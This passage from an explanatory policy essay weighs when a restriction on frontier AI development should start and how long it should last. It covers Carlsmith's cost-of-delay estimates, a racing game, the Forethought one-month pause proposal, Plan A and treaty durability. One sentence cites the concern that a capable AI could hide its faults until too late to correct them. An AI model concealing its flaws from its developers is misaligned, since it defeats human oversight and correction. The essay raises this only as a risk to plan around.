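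Waiting does harm, because people go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilisation goes on facing nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith estimates roughly a 0.75% yearly risk of death for each person and a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. By those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that is easy to achieve for some years but not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive today, sets a shorter limit, of a few years at most.

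Carlsmith also disputes the assumption that every country gains by racing whatever the others do. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival races, the country does better to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and being first may not be worth that. Each side then wants to do what the other does, so both racing and both holding back are stable. In this game, an inspector mainly has to reassure each side that the other is holding back. The numbers are illustrative, though, and a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would race anyway.

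The sceptics have the stronger argument on whether a restriction could prevent an intelligence explosion permanently. Their case that it couldn't delay one by months or a few years is weaker, because even an imperfect, temporary restriction could push the date back. How useful the delay would be depends on its length. Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a few months and probably more than a year, since a capable AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them, and developers may have to stop and retrain several times. If he is right, the seven months or so that American companies could gain by acting alone would help but not be enough. The several years Carlsmith has in mind would require China to take part too.

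### Acting now or near full automation

A one-year restriction would cause a longer delay if it were imposed later, when AI speeds up research more. With a speed-up of 1.7, people working without AI for a year would still make as much progress as they would have made with it in about seven months, so the restriction would delay later developments by only about five months. With a speed-up of 10, they would make little more than one month's worth of progress, and the delay would be nearly eleven months. If governments can sustain a restriction for only a limited time, this favours waiting until AI does most of the research.

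A Forethought note on governing an intelligence explosion proposes a pause at that stage. The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier development for one month once a panel of experts judged that an explosion was beginning. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention on new weapons, control of AI and other urgent questions. By then the danger would be easier to see, and better AI could help the delegates think it through. One month fits within the average US lead over China, and even within the longest recent lead of a single company. But the plan would fail if the explosion took only days or weeks. A commenter on the note also pointed out that the experts might declare an explosion that never came.

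Plan A also puts its main pause late. Axios' *First look* quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Most of that decade would come after AI had reached the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s. Such systems could do a great deal of alignment research, and Plan A holds that people could still contain them in guarded data centres.

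Long agreements tend to break down, which is another argument against starting a restriction too soon. Astral Codex Ten cites the New START nuclear arms treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. A restriction that began now could use up political support while AI's contribution to AI research was still modest, then collapse just as that contribution became large. Safety researchers would also spend the delay studying weaker models, whose faults may differ from those of the most concerning systems.

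Waiting to impose a restriction is also risky, because the reward for cheating would then be at its highest, more chips would be in place, and governments might miss the right time to act. METR and Anthropic differed by months over when Anthropic crossed its own threshold, and an American lead over China is about that long. Carlsmith adds that if AI makes biological weapons accessible to more people before defences improve, a pause becomes more dangerous the later it starts.

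Preparation would have to start before the restriction does. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop, and most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If governments began both at the end of 2026, both would be ready some time in 2028, the year the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research.
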